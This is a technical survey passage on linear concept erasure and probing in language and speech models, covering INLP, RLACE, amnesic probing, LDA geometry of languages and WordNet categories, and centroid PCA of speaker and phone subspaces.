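For this task they trained each probe on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen profession. The gap depends on gender information within each profession, and gender can be undetectable across all the biographies but still detectable among those of nurses. With BERT they used 300 probes, so the deletion could remove up to 300 of the 768 dimensions. It halved the gap and lowered accuracy by almost six points.

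Removing a concept lowers task accuracy much more when the concept is correlated with the task. In a separate experiment on tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues varied how strongly the author's race, inferred from dialect, was associated with positive sentiment. With no association, INLP lowered sentiment accuracy from 76 to 75 percent. When 80 percent of the positive tweets came from one group, accuracy dropped from 84 to 67 percent. Part of that loss is desirable, because the original classifier could use race as a shortcut. But 67 percent is well below the 75 percent reached after INLP when race and sentiment were not associated, which suggests that INLP also removed some information about sentiment.

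### One direction in place of a hundred

INLP's probes are trained to find the directions that classify best, but the earlier derivation showed that these are not the ones to remove. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion by describing removal as a game between two players. One player trains the best linear predictor of the concept that it can, and the other chooses a projection that deletes k dimensions and tries to make even the best predictor fail. INLP solves only the first player's problem, then deletes the directions it finds.

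For a predictor fitted by least squares and a concept with a single numerical label, the exact solution to the game is to delete the direction given by the covariance between the vectors and the label. When the label takes only two values and the data are centred, this is the mean-difference direction, while INLP's first classifier points along the discriminant direction. INLP will eventually make prediction impossible, but it may delete many more dimensions than necessary.

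Logistic regression has no such formula. The second player's choices are hard to optimise over, because a weighted average of two projections is generally not a projection, and optimisation works poorly on sets that leave out such averages. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore allowed the averages too. Their method, RLACE, repeatedly takes a small step to improve the predictor, takes a small step to change the averaged projection so that the predictor does worse, and moves the result back into the allowed set.

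They tested it on the biographies after compressing the BERT vectors to 300 dimensions. Always guessing the more common gender was right 53.5 percent of the time.

| Method | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
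| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

A single INLP round barely lowers the accuracy of the next gender probe, which is consistent with the high leakage that Naowarat and colleagues later measured for MLR. RLACE removes one dimension to achieve what INLP does by removing about a hundred, and profession accuracy stays seven points higher. The smaller number of dimensions doesn't fully explain this advantage, because RLACE does less damage than INLP even when both remove a hundred.

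In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from the many rounds INLP needed that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace. The 2022 experiments found that removing one direction was enough, on both GloVe and BERT. The theorem in *LEACE* shows that one is enough because two classes have only one difference between their averages. A long INLP run therefore mostly reflects how inefficient the probe's directions are for removal, not how many dimensions the concept occupies.

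According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), INLP and RLACE have the same goal when judged by the same linear probes, and differ only in construction. That goal is narrower than fairness. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied RLACE to a BERT model fine-tuned on professions, accuracy at predicting gender fell from 96.9 to 54.6 percent, but the gap between women and men barely changed, from 0.123 to 0.117. They concluded that the connection between decodable gender and unequal treatment is not clear-cut.

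INLP and RLACE also aim only to stop linear classifiers from recovering a concept, so nonlinear ones may still succeed. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) repeated the GloVe experiment and tested the cleaned vectors with a nonlinear classifier, which recovered gender with 94.4 percent accuracy after INLP and 92.5 percent after RLACE. The paper's own method keeps the INLP loop but uses small neural networks as probes, and moves each vector along the gradient of the network's output towards its decision boundary. The nonlinear classifier's accuracy then fell to 69.9 percent, which is still well above chance.

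### Deleting a property to see whether the model uses it

Removal can also help test whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) that probe accuracy cannot show this. They trained models on tasks in which a property such as verb tense or subject number was either necessary or useless. Probes predicted the property about equally well in both cases, even when the word vectors were trained from scratch and so could not have picked it up from an earlier task.

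*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed deleting the property and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse once part of speech is deleted. If they don't, BERT probably doesn't use it. The paper used INLP to delete the property from BERT's last-layer vectors, then passed the altered vectors to the layer that turns them into word predictions.

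Any deletion might harm a model, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows the version in which BERT can see the word it has to output, where its accuracy is about 94 percent before any deletion.

| Property | Labels | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after INLP | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 41 | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
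| Fine part of speech | 45 | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 19 | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the method's usefulness. A probe can detect where phrases start and end much better than chance, yet removing this information from BERT's last layer does not hurt its word predictions, possibly because BERT uses it only in earlier layers. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much deleting the property hurt word prediction.

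Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Deleting it lowers accuracy by 32 points, compared with fewer than five for deleting as many random directions. The effect depends heavily on the kind of word. With the target word hidden from BERT, accuracy fell from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the" and from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. BERT predicted "rotate" and "say" in place of words such as "and" and "of". A likely explanation is that there are only a few conjunctions but thousands of nouns, so knowing that a word is a conjunction narrows the candidates much more.

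The row for grammatical relations is much less reliable, although Elazar and colleagues count relations among the properties that matter for word prediction. With 41 labels, each INLP round deletes 41 directions, so 18 rounds removed 738 of the 768 dimensions. Deleting 738 random directions does nearly as much harm. With the target word hidden, both deletions left the same accuracy, 4.67 percent, so by the researchers' own criterion this is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Most of the 738 directions were probably unnecessary. The averages of 41 classes can differ along at most 40 directions, so removing those 40 with an orthogonal projection would have been enough to defeat linear probes on the data used to fit the projection.

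Elazar and colleagues ran a second control to check whether INLP had deleted more than the property itself. They gave the true labels back to the model, as an extra 32 numbers per word, and retrained the word-prediction layer. If only the property was missing, accuracy should recover to the original 94 percent plus the three to four points that the extra labels and retraining add even without any deletion. Coarse part of speech reaches that level, at 97.3 percent. Fine part of speech, at 92.7 percent, falls a few points short, and grammatical relations, at 73.8 percent, fall far short.

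Information deleted from one layer can also reappear in later ones. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered most of it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. INLP had left non-linear traces, which the following layers turned back into a linear form.

### When the probe relies on the wrong feature

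Correlated concepts cause a more serious problem for probe directions than noise does. If a gender probe partly relies on profession features, removing its direction also removes some of the information about profession. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the gender features alone give perfect accuracy.

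The proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest input. Logistic regression approaches the same solution when a linear boundary can separate the classes and training continues long enough without a penalty on the weights. An example with four invented people shows the mechanism. Each person has one number for profession (positive or negative) and another for gender.

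| Person | Profession number | Gender number | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | woman |
| B | −1 | 3 | woman |
| C | −1 | −1 | man |
| D | 1 | −3 | man |

The gender number alone classifies everyone correctly, and the nearest people, A and C, are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The sum of the gender and profession numbers is 2 for both women and −2 for both men. Using the sum is no more accurate, but it increases the distance to the boundary to 1.41, so a margin-maximising probe gives profession as much weight as gender. It is enough for profession and gender to agree for A and C, the people closest to the original boundary, even if they don't go together in the data as a whole.

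INLP then projects out the direction (1, 1). This moves A and C to (0, 0), which erases their professions. B moves to (−2, 2) and D to (2, −2), so the profession number of each now also depends on gender. A second round deletes what is left. Removing the difference between the class averages instead would have left every profession intact, because here that difference runs exactly along the gender axis. This advantage disappears when gender and profession correlate across the whole dataset, because the class averages then differ in profession as well.

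Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers trained only on examples that all had the same value of the unwanted concept. The classifiers could not have learned to use the concept, so deleting it should change nothing. The tasks included deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, where the unwanted concept was the presence of words like "never"; detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, where it was the author's gender; and judging a tweet's sentiment, where it was the author's race.

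INLP harmed these classifiers whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data it was given. On the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero. On both tweet tasks, it fell below 60 percent. Stopping INLP early can also do harm. Kumar and colleagues tested this on an artificial task where sentence length was the unwanted concept. In the round when accuracy first dropped, changing the length alone shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percent, more than it had before the deletion.

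This is a serious problem for amnesic probing. A classifier that never used a concept still got worse when INLP deleted it, and under amnesic probing, that drop would have counted as proof that the classifier used the concept. Elazar and colleagues had warned that their probes can rely on any feature that correlates with the labels, and that the deleted information only approximates the property. Their second control partly answers the objection, because returning the labels would not fully restore the accuracy if INLP had deleted much else. The result for coarse part of speech holds up under this control, but the result for grammatical relations does not.

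Retraining the final layer after the projection also gives applications some protection, because the layer can adapt to shifted features. Ravfogel and colleagues retrain it in their INLP experiments, while Kumar and colleagues keep it fixed in their main experiments. With retraining, the total accuracy loss on the biographies was under six points. But retraining cannot restore what the projection has deleted, and accuracy on the most unbalanced tweets fell by 17 points even with retraining.

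RLACE's results on the biographies show that deleting fewer dimensions reduces the damage, but doing so does not establish which feature the deleted direction represents. Iskander and colleagues respond to another point in the critique, that repeated projections shrink the vectors until nothing is left. They avoid this by using neural probes and moving each vector to a curved boundary, which does not reduce the number of dimensions. But a neural probe can rely on a correlated feature just as a linear one can, and Kumar and colleagues expect every probe-based method to fail in similar ways.

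They recommend routinely testing any removal method on a classifier that never used the concept. They also propose measuring accuracy on examples where the usual correlation is reversed, such as male nurses, and comparing it with the accuracy of such a classifier. Where possible, they would avoid probes and train on pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted concept. Such pairs are easy to write for negation but hard for the dialect of a tweet.

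### A probe vector that changes with the sample

Probe weights also vary between training runs, partly because of sampling errors in the inverse covariance matrix. Two samples of data for the same concept can therefore give noticeably different directions. This affects recent work in which researchers use probe weights to push large language models towards truthful answers or a different tone.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) modelled the variation in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*. They chose 16 concepts in four groups (sports events, populated places, animals and film genres) and had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions that fit each concept and 5,000 that do not. For each concept, they drew 1,000 descriptions of each kind and trained a logistic regression on the vectors of Llama-2 or Gemma, repeating this 1,000 times to get 1,000 weight vectors. They summarised these with a Gaussian distribution,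 using a separate mean and variance for each coordinate, and drew new concept vectors from around its centre.

They call the result a Gaussian concept subspace. It is a distribution of similar vectors around an average vector, and it describes how uncertain the concept's direction is. It is not a subspace in the sense used so far, because it does not consist of all linear combinations of a set of directions. A concept with a wide distribution could still have only one dimension.

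For "bird", the cosine similarity between the trained weight vectors was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, so the vectors pointed in roughly the same direction but differed too much to ignore when comparing the geometry of two concepts. The vectors drawn from the centre of the Gaussian had similarities above 0.93 and classified as well as the trained ones or slightly better. In all three models, concepts from the same group had more similar vectors than concepts from different groups. This agrees with the hierarchy that Hernandez and Andreas found for parts of speech, although here all the texts came from one language model, whose recurring phrasing could contribute to the similarity.

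Zhao and colleagues also used the vectors for steering. They prompted Llama-2 to write angry film reviews and added a "joyful" direction to its representations at different strengths. GPT-4o then rated how joyful the reviews were and how repetitive or chaotic they had become (lower is better for the second rating).

| Direction | Highest joy score | Incoherence at that strength |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 1.80 | 5.44 |
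| One probe trained on all the data | 3.02 | 5.92 |
| Average of vectors from the centre of the Gaussian | 2.98 | 4.86 |

The single probe and the Gaussian produce almost the same amount of joy, but the Gaussian produces more fluent text. This advantage may come largely from averaging many probes rather than from the distribution. The steering vector was an average of many samples from a symmetric distribution, so it should lie very close to the mean of the thousand probes. Samples from wider parts of the distribution should have nearly the same average, yet their highest joy scores ranged from 2.46 to 2.72. Differences of that size may therefore be noise from the generated reviews and their ratings.

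## Linear discriminant analysis: axes for language, position and word category

LDA computes its directions in one step, without the training loop that a probe needs. Two text studies have used it, one to describe how 88 languages lie in a multilingual model and the other to describe how the vector for "mammal" relates to the vector for "animal". In speech, Naowarat and colleagues fitted LDA to phones and speakers in HuBERT as one of their five estimators.

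### At most n − 1 axes, ranked by separation

With n classes, LDA returns at most n − 1 axes, ranked by how well they separate the classes, so a plot of the first two or three axes shows the classes at their most distinct.

LDA ranks its axes without regard to which distinctions interest the researcher. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) applied LDA to all 17 parts of speech in a large annotated corpus. The first three of the 16 axes mostly separated punctuation, numbers and symbols, and left nouns, verbs and the other tags clustered together. They had to run LDA again on a few chosen tags to separate nouns from verbs.

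Estimating the within-class covariance is the difficult step in LDA. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the sample within-class variance is zero along some directions, and the ratio of between-class to within-class variance can be infinite there. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which gives every direction some variance by mixing the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. As the identity matrix gets more weight, LDA's direction moves closer to the difference between the class averages.

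The two main studies are at opposite ends of this range. Chang and colleagues had 352,000 vectors of 768 numbers each for their language axes. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, had as few as 50 words in a category and 2,048 numbers per word, so they needed shrinkage.

### Languages, positions and parts of speech in XLM-R

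Chang and colleagues asked how XLM-R, which uses one set of parameters for all its languages, keeps them apart while still representing what they share. They fed it web text in 88 languages and fitted LDA three times, each with a different set of labels. They credit the idea to Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2021), who used LDA to find axes that separate languages and reported that these axes encode language families and grammatical traits. Chang and colleagues added plots of the vectors along such axes and extended the method to properties that languages share.

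| Label | Classes | Vectors per class | Pattern in the plots | Layers with a similar picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 88 | 4,000 | loose clusters by language family | 3 to 11, nearly identical in 5 to 9 |
| Position in the text | every 16th of 512 positions | 8,000 | curves, rings and spirals | 2 to 11 |
| Part of speech | a few chosen tags | 8,000 | clusters by tag, whatever the language | 1 to 10 |

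For the last column, Chang and colleagues computed the axes once, at layer 8, and then projected the vectors of the other layers onto them. The plots for layers 5 to 9 look almost the same, and the first ten language axes behave similarly. These layers evidently leave a vector's coordinates along the language axes mostly unchanged and change it in other directions. In the earliest layers and the last one, languages cluster more by script than by family, probably because those layers are closest to the written tokens that the model reads or predicts.

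Position is the easiest of the three properties to explain. XLM-R adds a vector for each position to its input, and these vectors are the same in every language, so we would expect the position axes to be independent of language. Along some axes, the positions form a curve from the start of the text to the end. Along others, they form a ring, which Chang and colleagues call a torus, so a token's angle repeats at regular intervals. A three-dimensional spiral combines the two. They suggest that the curve gives a token's absolute position and the ring its distance from nearby tokens, and that the model needs both. They also found spirals without LDA, in the directions along which the vectors vary most, so the shape is not a product of LDA. Position therefore lies in a linear subspace, but the positions do not fall along a straight line within it.

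Part of speech is a harder test because XLM-R never receives part-of-speech labels. Nouns from different languages can share a region only if training has aligned them. When Chang and colleagues fitted LDA to nouns, verbs and adjectives from many languages together, the vectors grouped roughly by tag and not by language. They gave each token every tag it had anywhere in the annotated corpus, which covered 61 of the 88 languages. "Run" would therefore count as both a noun and a verb in any sentence. Such errors should blur the clusters, so the fact that clusters appeared is more convincing.

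The researchers judged all of this evidence by eye from plots. They did not report how accurately a probe predicts language or part of speech from the LDA axes, or how much information about either remains outside them. Naowarat and colleagues say their warning about several high-retention subspaces applies to work including this study and those of Hernandez and Andreas and of Park and colleagues.

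The plots are even weaker evidence that the properties occupy perpendicular directions, because Chang and colleagues made the axes perpendicular before plotting. This includes the plots in which one axis separates languages and the other two encode position, which make the two properties look independent. Chang and colleagues also warn that small subspaces tend to be orthogonal in a high-dimensional space anyway. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.04, so they are within roughly two degrees of a right angle. Chang and colleagues add that they chose properties that were unlikely to correlate with one another.

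Texts in different languages also differ in other ways. If the Thai web text is mostly about shopping and the Finnish text mostly about politics, an axis that separates Thai from Finnish will partly encode topic. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility. They also note that 52 of their 88 languages are Indo-European, only two are African and none is Native American, so the study may overstate how similarly the model represents different languages.

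### Shifting a text into another language

Chang and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed XLM-R's predictions, using different directions from those in the LDA plots. For each language, they used the average vector and a subspace found by singular value decomposition (SVD), which returns the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Half of the language subspaces had 335 dimensions or fewer. Projecting a language's vectors onto its own subspace made XLM-R only slightly worse at predicting text in that language.

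They then tried to change a text's language from A to B inside the model by altering the vectors in one layer in two ways.

- *Shifting* added the difference between the average of B and the average of A to every vector.
- *Projecting* kept only the part of a vector that lies in B's subspace, and replaced the rest with B's average.

To measure the effect, they listed the tokens that occur at least once per million in each language, set aside 945 tokens that nearly all languages share (mainly numerals, punctuation and short letter sequences), and counted how many of XLM-R's predictions were on each list. Without any change, 75 percent of the predictions were on the list for A, and 10 percent were on the list for B because the lists overlap. Shifting and projecting each raised the share for B by a similar amount, and doing both raised it to 47 percent and lowered the share for A to 21 percent.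 A random prediction would be on a given language's list 5.4 percent of the time.

Changing the vectors changed the output, which is evidence that XLM-R uses this structure as well as forming it. Results varied widely across language pairs, with standard deviations of 11 to 25 percentage points. The measure also counts any token from B's list as a success, even one that makes no sense in the sentence, so it does not show that XLM-R translates.

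The shift moves the vectors along the difference between language means, whereas LDA returns discriminant directions. The experiment therefore supports the claim that XLM-R uses the difference between language means. It does not show the effect of moving the vectors along the LDA axes, which Chang and colleagues only plotted.

The same study does make LDA's main assumption, that all classes form clouds of the same shape with different centres, more plausible for languages. Chang and colleagues subtracted each language's average and found that, in layers 6 to 11, two languages' clouds typically differed no more than if one had been rotated by five degrees, or stretched or squeezed by a factor of 1.6 along each axis. A factor of 1.6 in length is about 2.6 in variance, so the assumption holds only approximately.

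### A vector with a length for every category

Park and colleagues applied LDA to a different kind of vector, the *unembedding*. A language model such as Gemma has one unembedding for every token in its vocabulary, so Gemma-2B has 256,000. A token's unembedding is the same in every sentence, so "bank" has only one. To predict the next token, the model compares each unembedding with the context vector, which represents the text so far. The larger the dot product between the two, the more probable the token.

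Adding a direction that stands for "animal" to the context vector should make animal words more likely and change nothing else. In particular, it should not make "dog" more likely relative to "cat", so both words must have the same dot product with the direction. Park and colleagues prove that a perfect "animal" direction must give every animal token the same positive value and, with a suitable choice of origin, every other token the value zero. They use the shared value as the length of the category's vector. This makes it possible to add and subtract categories, which is meaningless for directions without lengths. For example, the step from "mammal" to "bird" is the "bird" vector minus the "mammal" vector.

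This implies a prediction about hierarchies. Adding the "animal" vector should not change the odds between mammals and birds, so it should be perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "bird" vectors. By a similar argument, the "animal" vector should be perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors. Three invented vectors illustrate this.

| Category | Vector | Minus "animal" |
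|---|---|---|
| animal | (2, 0, 0) | – |
| mammal | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| bird | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The vector for each subcategory, such as "mammal" or "bird", is the "animal" vector plus an extra part perpendicular to it, so the full "mammal" vector is not perpendicular to "animal". The "mammal" and "bird" vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because they share the "animal" component. Park and colleagues conclude that searching for separate "animal", "mammal" and "bird" features will make them hard to distinguish, and that it would be better to search for "animal" and the extra parts.

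Park and colleagues first whiten the unembeddings using the covariance of the whole vocabulary, then estimate each category's vector with a variant of LDA. If m is the average of the category's whitened word vectors and W is a shrinkage estimate of their covariance, the category's vector points along W⁻¹m, and its length is the dot product of m with the unit vector in that direction. Unlike ordinary LDA, which pools the covariance of all classes, this version uses only the category's own. Multiplying by W⁻¹ favours directions along which the category's words have nearly the same value, as the theory requires. Shrinkage keeps the result similar to m, but the words scattered more widely when Park and colleagues projected them onto m instead.

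### 957 categories from WordNet

The categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, with "dog" under "mammal", for example. Park and colleagues kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, counting plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They estimated each category's vector from 70 percent of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for all other words, the held-out members averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the average for held-out members also fell to about 0.

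This is good evidence that the vectors capture something the words in a category share. The test may be somewhat easier than it looks, because "dog" could be among the training words and "Dogs" among the test words. Categories with the same parent in the hierarchy, such as "mammal" and "bird", also had similar vectors, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling.

Park and colleagues then calculated how adding the difference between two categories to the context vector changes predictions. The figures below are changes in log-odds between pairs of words, with standard deviations.

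| Difference added | Effect on pairs from those two categories | Other pairs | Effect on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal and reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal and food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete and player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The odds of a mammal word over a reptile word do not change on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.22, the odds for a typical pair rise or fall by a factor of about three.

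These numbers are closer to a check on how well LDA fits than to the result of a steering experiment. The change in log-odds equals the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembeddings, so it is the same for every text, and computing it doesn't require running the model. Park and colleagues also used the full word lists here both to estimate the vectors and to measure the effect. LDA chooses a direction that separates a category's words from other words and gives the category's own words similar values, so a good fit on those words would produce a large effect between categories and a small one within them.

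As predicted, the parent's vector was also nearly at right angles to the difference between the child and parent vectors for most noun categories, with a cosine close to zero. Results were similar for the verb categories and for the noun categories in LLaMA-3-8B.

The result depends on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred the unembeddings but did not whiten them, the cosines were no longer near zero. Whitening changes angles because the dot product of two whitened averages is m₁ᵀS⁻¹m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the original averages minus the overall mean. The same S⁻¹ turns mean-difference directions into discriminant directions. In the earlier example with two numbers, the mean-difference directions of the two unrelated concepts are perpendicular before whitening and about 55 degrees apart after it. The right angles in Gemma therefore depend on both the unembeddings and how angles are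 measured. Park and colleagues chose this measure because, in their earlier theory, it makes concepts that can vary freely, such as a text's language and a character's sex, perpendicular.

### Random categories are orthogonal too

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that whitening could also produce right angles whatever the categories mean. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the published code on five made-up categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated things, and the plots showed the same right angles as for animals. So did plots for animal categories with random unembeddings in place of Gemma's trained ones. Park and colleagues had also reported that the members of a set such as mammals, birds and fish form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions). The random categories did this too, as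 almost any few points in 2,048 dimensions would.

An example with six words shows why. Suppose that whitening has made the vectors of "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond" perpendicular, all with length 1. The parent category contains all six words, the child category contains the first three, and each category's vector is the average of its words. The dot product of the two averages is 3 × ⅓ × ⅙, or ⅙. The dot product of the parent's average with itself is 6 × ⅙ × ⅙, which is also ⅙. The difference between child and parent is therefore exactly perpendicular to the parent, even though the categories are arbitrary, because the child's words are a subset of the parent's. Whitening cannot make 256,000 tokens exactly perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions, but random vectors in that many dimensions come close, with cosines of about 0.02.

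In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Park accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a revised version of the paper that includes them. One baseline gives each category a random parent. The cosine is then far from zero, which he takes as evidence that the right angles are not just an effect of high dimensions. But subtraction alone would produce this result, because the difference between two perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of −0.71 with the one subtracted. The baseline shows that the relation does not hold between arbitrary categories, but not that it depends on meaning.

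A second baseline shuffles the unembeddings but keeps the category lists. The right angles remain after shuffling, as expected from the six-word example, and Park and colleagues derive the same result in an appendix. To avoid this, they estimated each category from its own random 70 percent of words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine then moved to around −0.2 with shuffled unembeddings but stayed close to zero with the real ones.

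This last comparison answers part of the objection, but it supports a more modest claim than the theory makes. If the vectors are averages, the difference between child and parent is perpendicular to the parent exactly when the child's words score as high on the parent's vector, on average, as the parent's own words do. For example, mammal words, including those missing from the animal sample, must score as high on the animal vector, on average, as animal words in general. Real categories meet this condition and shuffled ones don't because only the real ones contain words that resemble one another. The test on held-out words had already shown nearly the same thing. A reader who tried to reproduce *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, noticed a related difference. Random sets of tokens also formed simplices, but their corners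 lay closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

The two sides also disagree about whether opposite concepts should point in opposite directions. Golechha and colleagues plotted words for joy in a plane defined by "sadness" and "emotions" and found them at right angles to sadness. They objected that opposites should point in opposite directions. If they do not, pushing a model away from sadness will not push it towards joy. Park replied that the plot contained no estimate of the "joy" vector. He estimated that vector from Golechha and colleagues' word lists, and its cosine with "sadness" was 0.22. A mild similarity fits his theory, since joy and sadness are both emotions, just as mammals and birds are both animals. In that theory, the difference between the two vectors gives the direction for steering from one to the other.

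*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) accepts the hierarchy but explains it instead by how often words appear near one another in text. From these statistics, it predicts that the first principal components of simple word vectors separate broad branches of WordNet and later components separate finer ones. The prediction held, and the same pattern appeared in large language models. The paper concludes that the hierarchical arrangement is real and robust but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

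LDA on unembeddings is also limited in scope. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that it can handle only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes a relation as simple as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, and that it describes only the model's last step. Park and colleagues themselves call the geometry of the internal layers an open question, because their whitening works only for the final layer. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses LDA to fit a direction and a cut-off for each attribute, and treats everything beyond the cut-off as having the attribute. This allows one category to contain another without requiring a particular angle between their directions.

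## Centroid PCA: phones, speakers and word timing in speech models

Centroid PCA (CPCA) needs only class averages, which suits speech models because they produce so many vectors. HuBERT, for example, produces 180,000 per hour of audio. Researchers have used CPCA to test whether these models represent who is speaking separately from which phones are spoken. More recently, it has shown that the vectors trace a circle about once per word. Both results describe averages, and individual frames follow them less closely than they appear to in plots.

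### What averaging cancels and what it discards

The vector for a frame depends on the phone, the speaker, the neighbouring sounds, the loudness of the recording and other factors. CPCA averages each speaker's frames to isolate the speaker. People who read English texts aloud use phones in similar proportions, so the phones contribute about the same amount to every speaker's average. PCA then subtracts the overall mean, which removes that shared contribution and leaves mostly the differences between voices. Averaging each phone's frames across many speakers isolates the phones in the same way.

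Averaging also reduces random error, by a factor of √n for n independent measurements. Eight minutes of speech at one frame every 10 milliseconds gives 48,000 frames, so the factor would be about 219 if the frames were independent. In practice it is smaller, because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

The last step is to run PCA on the averages and keep the leading components. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (Liu, Tang and Goldwater, 2023) reports that PCA on individual frames took far more computation and did not give the clear patterns found with averages. PCA on frames finds the directions along which the frames vary most, whatever the cause, including variation within classes that PCA on averages excludes.

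CPCA discards the spread of the frames within each class, so it cannot distinguish two speakers with the same average, even if one has a monotonous voice and the other a lively one. It also does not measure whether the gap between two averages is large compared with the scatter of the frames around them. If the gap is 1, a probe can identify the speaker from a single frame when the frames scatter by 0.1, but only rarely when they scatter by 10. LDA and LEACE both take this scatter into account.

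### Voices and phones in APC and CPC

Liu and colleagues reasoned that phone and speaker vary independently, because anyone can say any phone. They therefore expected a model that predicts speech efficiently to represent the two in orthogonal subspaces. They tested this on two CPC models of different sizes and one APC model, using recordings of 40 people reading aloud for eight minutes each, with labels for 39 phones.

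They ran CPCA once on the speaker averages and once on the phone averages, then computed the absolute cosine between each speaker direction and each phone direction. For the 20 leading speaker directions in the larger CPC model, the cosine with the closest phone direction averaged 0.13 (about 83 degrees), and the highest was 0.26 (about 75 degrees).

As with the XLM-R plots, these angles are weaker evidence than they seem. In the vectors' 512 dimensions, even the closest of 39 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.11 with a given line. Showing that training separated the two subspaces requires comparing trained models with untrained ones, which a later study did.

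Liu and colleagues also averaged the frames for each combination of speaker and phone and ran PCA on the 1,560 averages. Of the 13 leading directions, ten matched only phone directions, one matched only a speaker direction, and two matched both. The leading direction placed vowels at one end and sounds like "s" and "ch" at the other, with no visible difference between speakers. The two mixed directions separated men's voices from women's but also kept the phones in a consistent order, so gender and phone are not fully separate here.

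The numbers of speakers and phones were almost equal, so the ten-to-one split means that phones account for much more of the variation. This fits the training of Liu and colleagues' CPC models, in which the decoys came from the same speaker as the true audio, so recognising the voice would not have helped. Liu and colleagues leave open why the models represent speakers at all.

### Removing the voice and keeping the sounds

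If the subspaces are perpendicular, deleting the speaker subspace should leave the phone information intact. Liu and colleagues tested this by projecting out all 40 speaker directions, then training linear probes on single frames and running an *ABX test*, which needs no training. The test compares three short stretches of speech, such as two recordings of "aba" and one of "apa", and counts an error if the vectors for one "aba" are closer to "apa" than to the other "aba". In the version below, one "aba" comes from a different speaker than the other two recordings.

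| Model | Speaker probe error | After removal | Phone probe error | After removal | ABX error | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC, large | 0.5% | 82.3% | 25.2% | 25.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| CPC, small | 10.2% | 84.7% | 36.5% | 37.2% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| APC | 15.5% | 85.5% | 36.3% | 36.8% | 9.8% | 9.2% |

The phone probe results hardly changed, while the ABX errors fell in all three models. A trained probe can learn to ignore differences in voice, but the ABX test compares plain distances, which grow when two recordings of the same sound come from different speakers. Removing the speaker directions therefore helps most in applications that have no labels to train on. The method requires speaker identities but not transcripts.

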